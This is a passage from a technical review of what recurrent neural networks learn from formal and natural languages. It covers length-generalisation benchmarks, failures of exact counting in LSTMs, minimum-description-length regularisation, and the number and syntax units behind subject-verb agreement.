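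Testing that second claim requires intervening on the hidden state. One way is to replace the hidden state at every step with the centre of its region. If the network's outputs don't change, the differences within a region don't matter, and the region works as a state. This is a better test than swapping the entire hidden state after one string for the one after another, which proves nothing because the network continues as if it had read the other string.

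The one-unit network shows how this test separates real machines from artefacts. Suppose again that the network accepts whenever its hidden state is at least 0.5. After it reads 110, its hidden state is 0.375, so it rejects. In the division into thirds, that state falls in a region whose centre is 0.5. Replacing the state with the centre makes the network accept, which shows that the counter is an artefact. The divisions into halves and quarters both pass the test, and both describe the network accurately, although the division into quarters is more detailed than the task requires.

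Oliva and Lago-Fernández came close to this test when they pushed hidden states out of their clusters and watched them return. McCoy et al. and Csordás et al. also intervened, but on stored sequences rather than automaton states. Weiss et al., Merrill and Tsilivis, Michalenko et al., and Muškardin et al. compared automata with networks without intervening. For small networks trained without added noise, the evidence that they follow the extracted rules is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that their clusters work as states.

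## Do the learned rules hold for longer and deeper strings?

A finite automaton or an exact counter works on strings of any length. A rule that only approximates the training strings usually fails once strings are long enough that a window of recent symbols fills up or a counter drifts. Researchers therefore train networks on short strings and test them on longer ones. They call success on the longer strings "length generalisation".

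The four views predict different results. If training merges hidden states into a finite machine, networks should handle regular languages at any length. If LSTM cells act as counters, LSTMs should also keep counting correctly on longer strings. If networks rely mostly on short-range statistics, accuracy should fall once the answer depends on symbols outside that range. The prediction view implies the least, because the training loss depends only on the training strings, and a network can fit those perfectly and still fail on every longer string.

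A string can get longer without nesting more deeply. Repeating the pair () never leaves more than one bracket open at a time, so 500 symbols of this pattern need no more memory than six. A string of 250 opening brackets followed by 250 closing ones also has 500 symbols, but it requires counting to 250.

### Fifteen tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with 20,910 models and fifteen tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. In each task, a network read an input string and then produced an output string, such as the input in reverse. Training inputs had at most 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 500. Besides standard networks, they trained simple recurrent networks that learned to control an added stack or tape. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols for the best of ten or more runs on some of the tasks.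 Guessing scores 50%, or 20% on the arithmetic and sorting tasks.

| Task | Class | Simple network | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Reversing a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | Context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
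| Writing a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Simple recurrent networks solved all four regular tasks but no task above the regular level. LSTMs solved the same four and the sorting task, which needs only a count of each kind of symbol. Networks with a stack solved three of the four context-free tasks. The results therefore match the memory each design provides, as the counter-and-stack view predicts.

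The transformers failed on three of the regular tasks, including parity. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the failures come from the transformers' positional encodings, which take values on long inputs that did not occur in training.

The hidden states of a simple network trained on parity formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the latest symbol. Parity needs only two states, so this is another automaton with redundant states. The networks with a stack never pushed anything onto it for parity. For reversal, they pushed every symbol and then popped them all, which is the textbook method.

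The scores come from each architecture's best run, so they don't show what it usually learns. They also don't prove that the rule holds at every length, and on some tasks that count as solved, accuracy fell slightly as strings grew. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to small numerical errors that accumulate. A network that failed on reversal could still have learned to reverse short strings correctly and run out of memory on longer ones, because reversing 500 random bits requires 500 bits of memory and training never required more than 40.

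### Training networks to accept or reject

Chomsky's hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to accept or reject strings. They used 18 languages, with 10,000 labelled training strings of up to 40 symbols for each, and tested the networks on strings of up to 500 symbols. Half the strings were correct. About half of the incorrect ones were random, and the rest were correct strings with a few symbols inserted, deleted or replaced, so that a network could not succeed by rejecting whatever looked odd.

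The researchers also measured inductive bias separately from whether a network could learn the rule at all, because a single score would mix the two. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. To measure it, they used only short strings to decide when to stop training, and averaged ten runs. To test whether a network could learn the rule at all, they used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop, and reported the best of 40 runs. The table gives both accuracies as percentages.

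| Language | Simple network, average | Simple network, best | LSTM, average | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 71 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Two kinds of bracket, depth up to 3 | 95 | 100 | 91 | 98 |
| More 1s than 0s | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| A string, a marker and its reversal | 70 | 95 | 74 | 95 |
| A string, a marker and its copy | 76 | 95 | 69 | 95 |
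| A list and its sorted version | 84 | 96 | 69 | 83 |

The networks' limits were roughly those Delétang and colleagues had found. The only languages any network solved perfectly were regular ones and the language of strings with more 1s than 0s, which needs one counter. Even on regular languages, success depended on the run. Simple networks averaged 71% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, although some runs were perfect.

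Changing the task also changed which networks succeeded. In Delétang and colleagues' version, simple networks and LSTMs perfectly followed moves around a ring of five positions and named the final one. When Butoi and colleagues added a proposed final position to the end of the string and asked whether it was correct, no architecture exceeded 93%. The networks tended to accept strings with the right format and the wrong final digit, even though a small automaton can check both. LSTMs also lost their advantage on sorting.

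The 95% scores on reversal are less impressive than they sound, because a network could score about 92% without comparing the two halves. A network that checks only for a single marker in the middle would reject nearly all random strings. It would also reject strings with a single insertion or deletion, because either edit moves the marker. It would wrongly accept most strings with a replacement, which make up about a third of the edited strings, or roughly 8% of all test strings.

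Butoi and colleagues also tried adding next-symbol prediction to the training objective, which should help if accurate prediction forces a network to track structure. It helped in only some cases, and it made LSTMs less accurate on parity. Training on the accept-or-reject label alone most often worked best.

### Why training misses exact counting

Counting was the one ability beyond finite automata that both studies found in LSTMs, but it fails on much longer strings. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained networks with a single recurrent unit on strings of one kind of bracket, up to 50 symbols long. At each symbol, the network had to indicate whether all brackets were closed. The LSTMs were almost perfect on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. On 100 strings of 1,000 symbols, however, none of the ten LSTMs got any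 string entirely right, and they made their first mistake after 917 symbols on average. The GRUs also got no strings entirely right. One of the ten ReLU networks got 4% right, and the others got none.

The test strings were also much deeper. El-Naggar (2024) reports in *What Really Counts*, a doctoral thesis that continues this work, that the maximum depth of a string averaged 8.5 open brackets in the training set and 56 in the 1,000-symbol set. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their count reached zero too early, as with the leaking counter described earlier.

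El-Naggar derived the exact conditions for counting with a single ReLU unit. An opening bracket changes the unit's value h to max(0, U h + a), and a closing bracket changes it to max(0, U h + b). The unit counts correctly on strings of every length only if

U = 1, a > 0 and b = −a

and these conditions are also sufficient. Setting U below 1 produces the same leak, setting it above 1 leaves something over at the end, and making a and b different in size produces unequal steps. Even the slightest deviation fails at some length. For linear units, which can also go below zero, *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) reports that trained weights came closer to the corresponding conditions as the training strings got longer, but never fully met them.

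To test whether gradient descent just fails to find the exact weights, El-Naggar started a linear unit with the correct ones. The unit read a string of brackets and had to indicate at the end whether there were more opening than closing ones. Its accuracy on 50-symbol strings was 100% before training. After training on strings of two symbols, it fell to 69.3%, about the same as for units that had started with random weights. With training strings of up to eight symbols, accuracy was 93.3%, still below its initial level.

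Training changes even a correct counter because a sigmoid output, like a softmax, never reaches exactly 0 or 1. Some loss always remains, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights to make the counter's answers more confident. El-Naggar then used an output clipped to the range from 0 to 1, with a squared-error loss. This gave the correct counter a loss of exactly zero, and training did not change its weights. But counting was still not reliably learnable, because some units that started with random weights remained at chance.

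For the ReLU unit, El-Naggar also computed the loss at a grid of points around the correct weights, using strings of up to 50 symbols. The unit counted correctly for longest with the correct weights, but other weights gave the lowest loss, for both kinds of loss. A slightly wrong counter gives the same answers on short strings and can have a lower loss because its outputs are more confident. When it does, longer training will not remove the error.

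### Counting the bits in the network

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found a similar mismatch in LSTMs trained to predict the next symbol. They set by hand the weights of an LSTM with three hidden units so that one memory cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. This network predicts a^n b^n with the correct probabilities for any n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings whose longest run of a's was 21.

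The validation strings went up to n = 71. The network with the lowest loss on them was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to predict the end of the string one b too early. Its loss on the training data matched the hand-built network's to three digits. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached a slightly lower loss but was less accurate on long strings.

The loss is nearly the same for these networks because the source rarely produces long strings. It adds another a and b with probability 0.7 each time, so the probability that a string has n of 73 or more is 0.7^73, or about five in a trillion. Getting all such strings wrong adds almost nothing to the average loss. A network can reduce its loss more by fitting accidents in the training sample, such as a slight excess of strings with n = 4.

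Developers often discourage such overfitting by adding a term to the loss that penalises large weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 the sum of their squares. Both work against exact counting, because an LSTM's gates need large weights to stay close to 0 or 1. The hand-built network uses values such as 127. When Lan and colleagues added either penalty, the hand-built network scored far worse than the trained one, and worse than networks with similar weights that counted less well.

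They proposed the minimum description length, or MDL, as a replacement. It is the total number of bits needed to write down the network and then the data with the network's help:

MDL = |H| + |D:H|

|H| is the number of bits needed to encode the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. |D:H| equals the cross-entropy loss summed over all symbols. Memorising a chance pattern in the training data reduces |H| + |D:H| only if it saves more bits in |D:H| than it adds to |H|.

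To compute |H|, the researchers write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator in binary, marking where each number ends. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, 127 takes about 19, and 0.357, or 357/1000, takes about 41. MDL therefore treats a large whole number like 127 as simpler than a small, precise one like 0.357, whereas L2 regularisation favours 0.357, with a penalty of 0.13 against 16,129. The hand-built LSTM scored about 3,920 bits and the best trained one about 5,880. The researchers also tried networks close to the hand-built one, and none scored better than it did.

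Gradient descent can't minimise this objective, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. The earlier *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) instead used an evolutionary search, which mutates networks and keeps those with better scores. The search found small networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and several other languages, and the paper proves these networks correct on every input.

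Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages, including two kinds of nested bracket and a fragment of English. They included a perfect network in the starting population and let the search change both weights and structure. On nested brackets, the network it selected under MDL had a test loss 2% above the optimum and took 327 bits instead of the original 579. The networks it selected with L1, L2 or no penalty had test losses 12% to 21% above the optimum.

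Their results with gradient descent are less dramatic. On the three languages where they could use it, training a perfect network without a penalty raised the test loss by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points relative to the optimum. Most of the larger increases came from L1 and L2 penalties at a single, fairly strong setting. Still, a small increase can matter a lot for long strings, since errors on them barely affect the loss.

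### Recurrence and length in recent models

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that reusing the same weights at every step is not enough for length generalisation, even for a finite-state rule. Models were given a list of swaps among five owners of coloured balls and asked who held which ball at the end. Only 120 arrangements are possible, so an automaton with 120 states can do this for any number of swaps. The models were recurrent transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly to the whole input instead of reading it one symbol at a time. They were trained on 2 to 10 swaps, with one repetition of the layers per swap.

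| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent transformer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Larger recurrent transformer | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Large ordinary transformer | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers. All these models were perfect on up to 10 swaps, and even the best were close to chance on 40 to 80. The input format mattered as much as the recurrence. The small recurrent model scored 90.6% on 11 to 19 swaps when each swap was a single symbol without a position code. Adding a code for absolute position reduced this to 18.0%, and writing the swaps as sentences, also with a position code, reduced it to 0.3%. A classic recurrent network has no position codes, which may be one reason it extends simple finite-state rules more easily.

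Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, examined how errors at later symbols influence the training of earlier steps. When the network learned an automaton that was the same in every example, with a correct answer given at every step, error signals that crossed from one block of 128 symbols to another contributed only about 2% of the overall weight update. When the network had to memorise new pairs of items in each example and recall them later, these signals contributed 26%, and cutting them off reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 0.6%.

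This supports the suggestion by Karpathy and colleagues that their LSTM learned from short quotations to keep track of long ones, since quotation marks follow the same rule throughout a text. Variable names, by contrast, differ from program to program, and only a later use of a name shows whether the network should have stored it.

Jiang's training method rescales the long-distance signal when it shrinks too much, without changing its direction. In a task that supplies a new automaton at the start of each example, it raised accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points at lengths of 16,000 to 128,000 symbols. In all 14 tests on longer text, it also reduced the loss of recurrent language models trained on stretches of about 4,000 tokens. These gains do not guarantee that a network has learned an exact rule.

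### Finite-state rules, counting and nesting

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, prove a theorem about which rules can be determined from short examples. Suppose a learner's answers depend on a quantity that keeps reaching new values as the input grows, such as a count or a position. Then, for any training length, another learner exists that behaves identically on all the training inputs but differently on some longer one. But if a learner's decisions can depend on only finitely many situations, examples up to some finite length are enough to determine the rule. Such learners can follow only finitely many rules, and each wrong rule fails on some finite input. A learner that is correct on all inputs up to the longest of these lengths must therefore be correct at every length its memory can handle.

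If two finite automata with at most k states each agree on all strings of up to 2k − 2 symbols, they agree on every string. A two-state learner that handles parity correctly on all strings of up to two symbols will therefore handle it correctly at any length. For a six-state learner and any rule that needs at most six states, strings of up to ten symbols are enough. The bound is useful only if a network uses few of its possible hidden states, as the parity network that stayed accurate at 10,000 symbols did after merging. The uneven averages reported by Butoi and colleagues show that training does not always produce such a network.

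An exact counter machine only has to distinguish zero from other values, but an LSTM's output layer and gates receive the count itself, or a squashed version of it. Training up to n = 21 does not determine how the output layer and gates will respond to a count of 73. LSTMs often count correctly at two or three times the training length, which a model limited to a short window could not do, but the evidence does not show that they are exact counter machines.

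For nested brackets, the answer depends on whether the depth is limited. If at most three brackets can be open at once, the language is regular, and the best simple network of Butoi and colleagues was perfect on strings more than ten times as long as those in training. Without a limit, the network needs memory that grows with the input, and the clearest successes come from networks with memory outside the hidden state. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion trained small recurrent controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. The controllers learned from step-by-step records of an expert's moves, a much richer signal than text. After training on numbers of up to three digits, the controllers added numbers of 5,000 digits. The researchers extracted finite-state machines from the controllers and proved that these machines perform the arithmetic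 exactly.

Classic recurrent networks trained on C or XML had no such grid, and they rarely needed one because a longer file usually has more brackets without nesting them more deeply.

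## Do networks trained on natural language use grammatical structure?

Researchers can check a network trained on parity or nested brackets against an exact rule, but nobody has written a complete grammar of a natural language such as English or Italian. Researchers therefore test one rule at a time, most often that a verb agrees with its subject in number. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys", although the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, an attractor.

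Researchers test subject-verb agreement by giving a language model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is". The model passes if the correct form has the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The task resembles closing a bracket, since the verb has to match a subject earlier in the string. But no symbol marks where the subject's phrase ends, so the network has to recognise this from the words.

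### Training on agreement and training on prediction

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia. They first trained a 50-unit LSTM directly on the agreement task. It read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural, with an error rate of 0.83%.

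That figure is weak evidence that the network uses grammar. Most verbs come soon after their subjects, and an LSTM that read only the common nouns in each sentence was wrong in just 4.2% of cases. Sentences with several attractors are a better test. With four attractors, the full LSTM was wrong 17.6% of the time, while error rates for the networks that read only nouns reached 84%. The full LSTM must have used other words, such as "of" and "that", to find the subject.

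The network also depended heavily on words such as "that". When the attractor was inside a relative clause, as in "The landmarks that this article lists here are", the error rate was 9.9%, and it rose to 25% without the word "that". In sentences with one attractor and no relative clause, it was only 3.2%. People instead make more agreement errors across a prepositional phrase than across a relative clause. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) examines such differences in more detail.

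Linzen and colleagues then trained an LSTM of the same size on next-word prediction alone. Its error rate was 6.78%, eight times that of the earlier network, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. A much larger LSTM from Google, with about a billion weights, still chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. With four attractors, it did worse than a model that always predicts a singular verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network this rule.

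### Grammatical nonsense in four languages

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) largely reversed that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs with two layers of up to 650 units on about 80 million words of Wikipedia text in each of four languages. On the earlier test sentences, their English network made far fewer errors than Google's and nearly matched the LSTM trained directly on agreement. They credited careful tuning but did not isolate which changes mattered. Greater size can't explain the improvement, since Google's network was much larger.

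A network might still pass the test by using meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", the plural verb is likely because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The researchers therefore replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. The opening "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network should still give "finds" a higher probability than "find", because the verb has to agree with "stays". The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

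| Model and sentences | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram model, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Full LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Full LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |

Word-by-word statistics can't explain these results, because the n-gram model did little better than guessing. The evidence for long memory is more mixed. An LSTM that saw only five words at a time came within about three points of the full one in Hebrew and Russian. In the Hebrew sentences, an average of only 3.6 words separates the two agreeing words, so the first often falls inside the window. In some Italian constructions, adjectives between the two words show the same number, which gives the network a nearer clue. The gap between the two LSTMs is largest in English,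 at 16 points, but the English test set contains only 41 original sentences, each with nine nonsense versions.

Native Italian speakers scored 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, three points above the LSTM. Among the 68 LSTMs trained for each language, those that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better at agreement, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 in absolute value. This supports the prediction view, although training for lower loss could improve both abilities without one requiring the other.

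### Information that is present and information that is used

Behavioural tests don't show how a network produces the verb form. Probes can show whether its hidden state encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, but the output layer may not use that information.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, developed a way to use probes to compare hypotheses about what a network computes. They trained GRUs with 15 units to solve spelled-out sums such as (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)). One way to solve this is to put 8 aside on a stack, work out the inner brackets and then combine the results. Another is to keep a single running total and track whether the surrounding brackets reverse the sign of each number. After the 7, the current result is −2 under the first method, while the running total under the second is 8 − 5 + 7 = 10. They trained probes for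 each method's intermediate values and found that the GRUs' hidden states fitted the running total better.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) applied probes to the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. Grammatical number was easiest to read from the second layer. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Probes trained at the subject worked poorly on the words that followed, and vice versa, so the network seemed to change how it stored number soon after reading the subject.

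To test whether the LSTM used this information, Giulianelli and colleagues paused it just after the subject, changed its hidden state slightly to move the probe's prediction towards the correct grammatical number, and then had it process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the 41 original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the 369 nonsense ones, which are small net gains of three and 18 sentences. The gains show that the information the probe detects affects a verb several words later. They don't measure the network's own ability, because the researchers supplied the right answer.

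Other work shows why such a test is necessary. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied an LSTM that restored missing word endings in Basque. Even when the LSTM chose the wrong ending, a probe could often recover the information needed for the right one. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that syntax probes failed to explain the grammatical test scores of 32 more recent language models.

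### Two units out of 1,300

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how an LSTM handles agreement. The researchers used the same English LSTM, which has 1,300 units across its two layers. They switched off one unit at a time by fixing its output at zero, then repeated the agreement test on 600 sentences of each type.

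Two units stood out. Removing unit 988 made the network much worse on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, and removing unit 776 made it much worse on plural subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means a drop of less than ten points.

| Beginning of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
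| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

No other unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when removed. Removing these two didn't matter when the verb directly followed the subject, because other units also carry number. The researchers found ten such short-range units in the second layer. They store the number of the latest noun, and switch when a noun with a different number appears. In simplified form, the network processes "the boys near the car" as follows:

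| Word read | the | boys | near | the | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range units | – | plural | plural | plural | singular |
| Unit 776 | – | plural | plural | plural | plural |
| Syntax unit | off | on | on | on | on |

Unit 776's gates can keep "car" from changing the value it stores. At "boys", the input gate opens and the memory cell stores the plural. The input gate then closes, although not completely until a word later, and the forget gate stays near 1. The cell therefore keeps its value until the verb, where its output weights raise the probability of plural verb forms. Removing unit 776 showed that this network relied on it, but Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether their LSTMs relied on the quotation cells.

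To find what controls when the gates open and close, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that carry information about sentence structure. They built sentences in which the number of unfinished phrases did not simply follow from a word's position, and predicted that number from the hidden state with an R² of 0.85. A few units contributed most to the prediction, and removing them together made the network worse at agreement in sentences with attractors.

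One of them, unit 1150, is the syntax unit in the table. It switches on at the subject, stays on until the main verb and then drops abruptly. It stays on even when other nouns and verbs come in between, so it does not simply switch off at the next verb. Its connections to the two number units are extreme compared with those from other units, at least seven standard deviations from the average. They push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which makes the number units hold their contents. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, the same connections let the number units take in new contents.

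The evidence is stronger for the number units than for this control mechanism. Removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so the evidence for its role comes from its activity, its connections and the effect of removing the whole group. The study also does not explain how unit 1150 distinguishes the main verb from a verb inside another clause.

Similar number units have been found in other networks. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more units reduced it to about 10%, because the networks then chose the singular by default. In 19 of the 20 networks,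 the most important unit showed the same pattern of gate activity as in English. Gender agreement also depended on a few units.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

A mechanism that holds one grammatical number should fail when a sentence requires it to hold two at once. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", "father" and its verb "watches" both come between "boys" and its verb "know". A stack would store the plural for "boys", add the singular for "father" on top, use the singular at "watches", and return to the plural at "know". An LSTM whose long-range unit already holds the plural has no reliable place to store the singular.

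The Italian networks failed as this account predicts. When the two subjects differed in number, the network that the researchers studied most closely usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, so it scored below chance. It did better than chance on the outer verb, although that verb was further from its subject. It also did better than chance on the inner verb when that verb directly followed its subject, because the short-range units could supply the number. It made almost no errors when the first subject's verb came before the second subject.

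Lack of memory can't explain the failure, because Hewitt and colleagues' bounded stack would need only four of each network's 1,300 units here.

The researchers also tested 61 Italian students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported violations. The students found the inner verb harder too, but stayed slightly above chance. They had practised on 40 sentences and received feedback after every answer, while the networks had only their training on Wikipedia.

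Sentences with two long-distance dependencies of this kind are rare, so a stack may have improved predictions too little for the networks to learn one. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) tested this with an artificial language in which they controlled how often nesting occurred. They varied the distance between subject and verb separately from the depth of nesting, and trained six types of recurrent network, including two with an added stack, on training sets of a million words each.

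All six types of network could handle longer distances than they saw in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. More examples of nesting therefore helped only up to roughly the depths in the training data. Adding a stack did not make the networks learn a rule that worked at every depth, even though stack networks had learned to reverse long strings in experiments by Delétang and colleagues. The LSTMs did best on the innermost and outermost verbs and worst on those in between, as if they had stored the first and last nouns.

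In one LSTM, a single unit encoded the grammatical number of several nouns at once. Having few long-range units therefore does not strictly limit how many subjects a network can track. The limit in the Italian networks more likely reflects what training rewarded.

Transformers had similar difficulties at first. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) found that adding a three-word phrase between the inner subject and its verb pushed their accuracy below chance. But Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that people in these experiments receive instructions, while the models had received none. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a large model given suitable prompts does better than people on almost all the nested structures. Learning from next-word prediction therefore doesn't rule out nested agreement, though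 this result doesn't show whether an LSTM could do the same.

### Near-whole numbers in the memory cells

The number units hold a value, but an LSTM's cells can also count. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) looked for signs of counting in LSTMs trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. In a network trained on plain text, most forget-gate values were close to 0 or 1, and the amounts added to the cells were mostly close to −1, 0 or 1, so the cell values clustered around whole numbers.

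This network, trained on ordinary text, showed the pattern that Merrill's saturated networks have by assumption. The small departures from −1, 0 and 1 also seemed to matter little. When the researchers rounded the additions to these values, the words most similar to "her" were still mainly words with the same grammatical role, such as "his", "my" and "the".

They then tested whether the cells counted the depth of phrases. The results were clearest when they added brackets to the text to mark where each phrase began and ended. One cell followed the nesting depth almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. This closely resembles the counting that Suzgun and colleagues found on artificial brackets, since every bracket to be counted was in the network's input.

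Other networks read brackets labelled with the type of phrase. No single cell tracked the depth of one type exactly, but a weighted sum of cells came very close, with a correlation of 0.995 for verb phrases. In the network trained on plain text, without brackets, the correlation was weaker but still positive. Shibata and colleagues describe no control for position in the sentence, which tends to increase with depth, and they did not alter the cells to test whether predictions got worse. The plain-text network has the components needed to count, but these results don't establish that it counts phrases.

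### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on recurrent networks has mostly measured grammatical ability with broader tests. *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale* (2025) trained several kinds of model on BabyLM, a collection of text designed to be closer in size to what a child hears. It tested them on BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical patterns. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The LSTM scored higher than a GPT-2 transformer trained on the same text and predicted the text better.

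More surprisingly, echo state networks with 16,384 or more units also scored higher on BLiMP than the GPT-2 trained on the same text. The recurrent weights in these networks keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only how the network reads its hidden state. The networks can't have formed number units by adjusting their recurrent connections, as the LSTMs did, so a good BLiMP score is weak evidence for such a mechanism. The result fits the earlier finding that even an untrained recurrent network keeps a useful record of recent symbols.

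Word frequencies can also affect scores on sentence pairs. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) stresses the need to control for them. It found that in English, French and German, models trained on speech to children usually did worse on such tests than models trained on Wikipedia.

Much of the recent work on mechanisms concerns transformers, and *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks an agreement circuit in Pythia, a family of openly available transformers, as it forms and then relies on fewer components. The test sentences, like those in the LSTM experiments, have a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. The result suggests that next-word prediction can produce a sparse agreement mechanism without LSTM gates.

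*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that, in seven large language models, the same units take part in several types of agreement. These units look more general than the mechanisms in the Italian LSTMs, which developed separately for number and gender. Neither transformer study confirms the details of the LSTM circuit, such as a syntax unit that controls the gates of two number units.

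### A grammar or a few trackers

The LSTMs learned something more abstract than common word sequences. They chose the right verb in nonsense sentences, and unit 1150 stayed active through clauses that had their own nouns and verbs. Lakretz and colleagues reasonably concluded from the English network that superficial shortcuts can't fully explain agreement.

However, the LSTMs used different agreement mechanisms in different situations, whereas a grammar applies the same rule to every subject and verb, no matter how deeply they are nested. Short-range units copied the number of the latest noun, one or two long-range units preserved the number of an outer subject, and the Italian networks defaulted to the singular when those long-range units were missing. The long-range part is close to a small finite automaton, which needs to record only whether a subject is waiting for its verb and whether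 that subject is singular or plural. This fits the weaker version of the merging view, in which only part of a network acts as an automaton.

This arrangement makes sense for a network trained on prediction, because a second protected slot would reduce the loss very little. Gulordava and colleagues estimate that their long-distance constructions occur in at most about 0.8% of sentences in Hebrew, where they are most common, and one long dependency inside another is rarer still.

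Agreement may also be the task on which recurrent networks perform best. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue from probes and interventions that current language models represent hierarchical structure. But they acknowledge that earlier models often relied on shortcuts. As an example, they cite a 2018 study by Thomas McCoy and others in which recurrent networks learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can bark is old" into a question, a speaker has to move "is", the verb of the main clause, rather than "can", which comes first. The networks learned a rule based on word order rather than clauses.

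Even when an LSTM tracks the structure correctly, other mechanisms can determine its output. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that when the English network chose the wrong verb, its long-range units almost always still held the correct grammatical number. They suspect that the short-range units, which had switched to the attractor's number, caused the error.

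## Is the cause the text, the architecture or the training?

If the prediction view or the short-range view is right, the cause is mostly the text. If the counter-and-stack view is right, the cause is the architecture, and if the merging view is right, it is the training process. Experiments that change one of these factors and hold the others fixed can help separate their effects.

### Random automata and shuffled English

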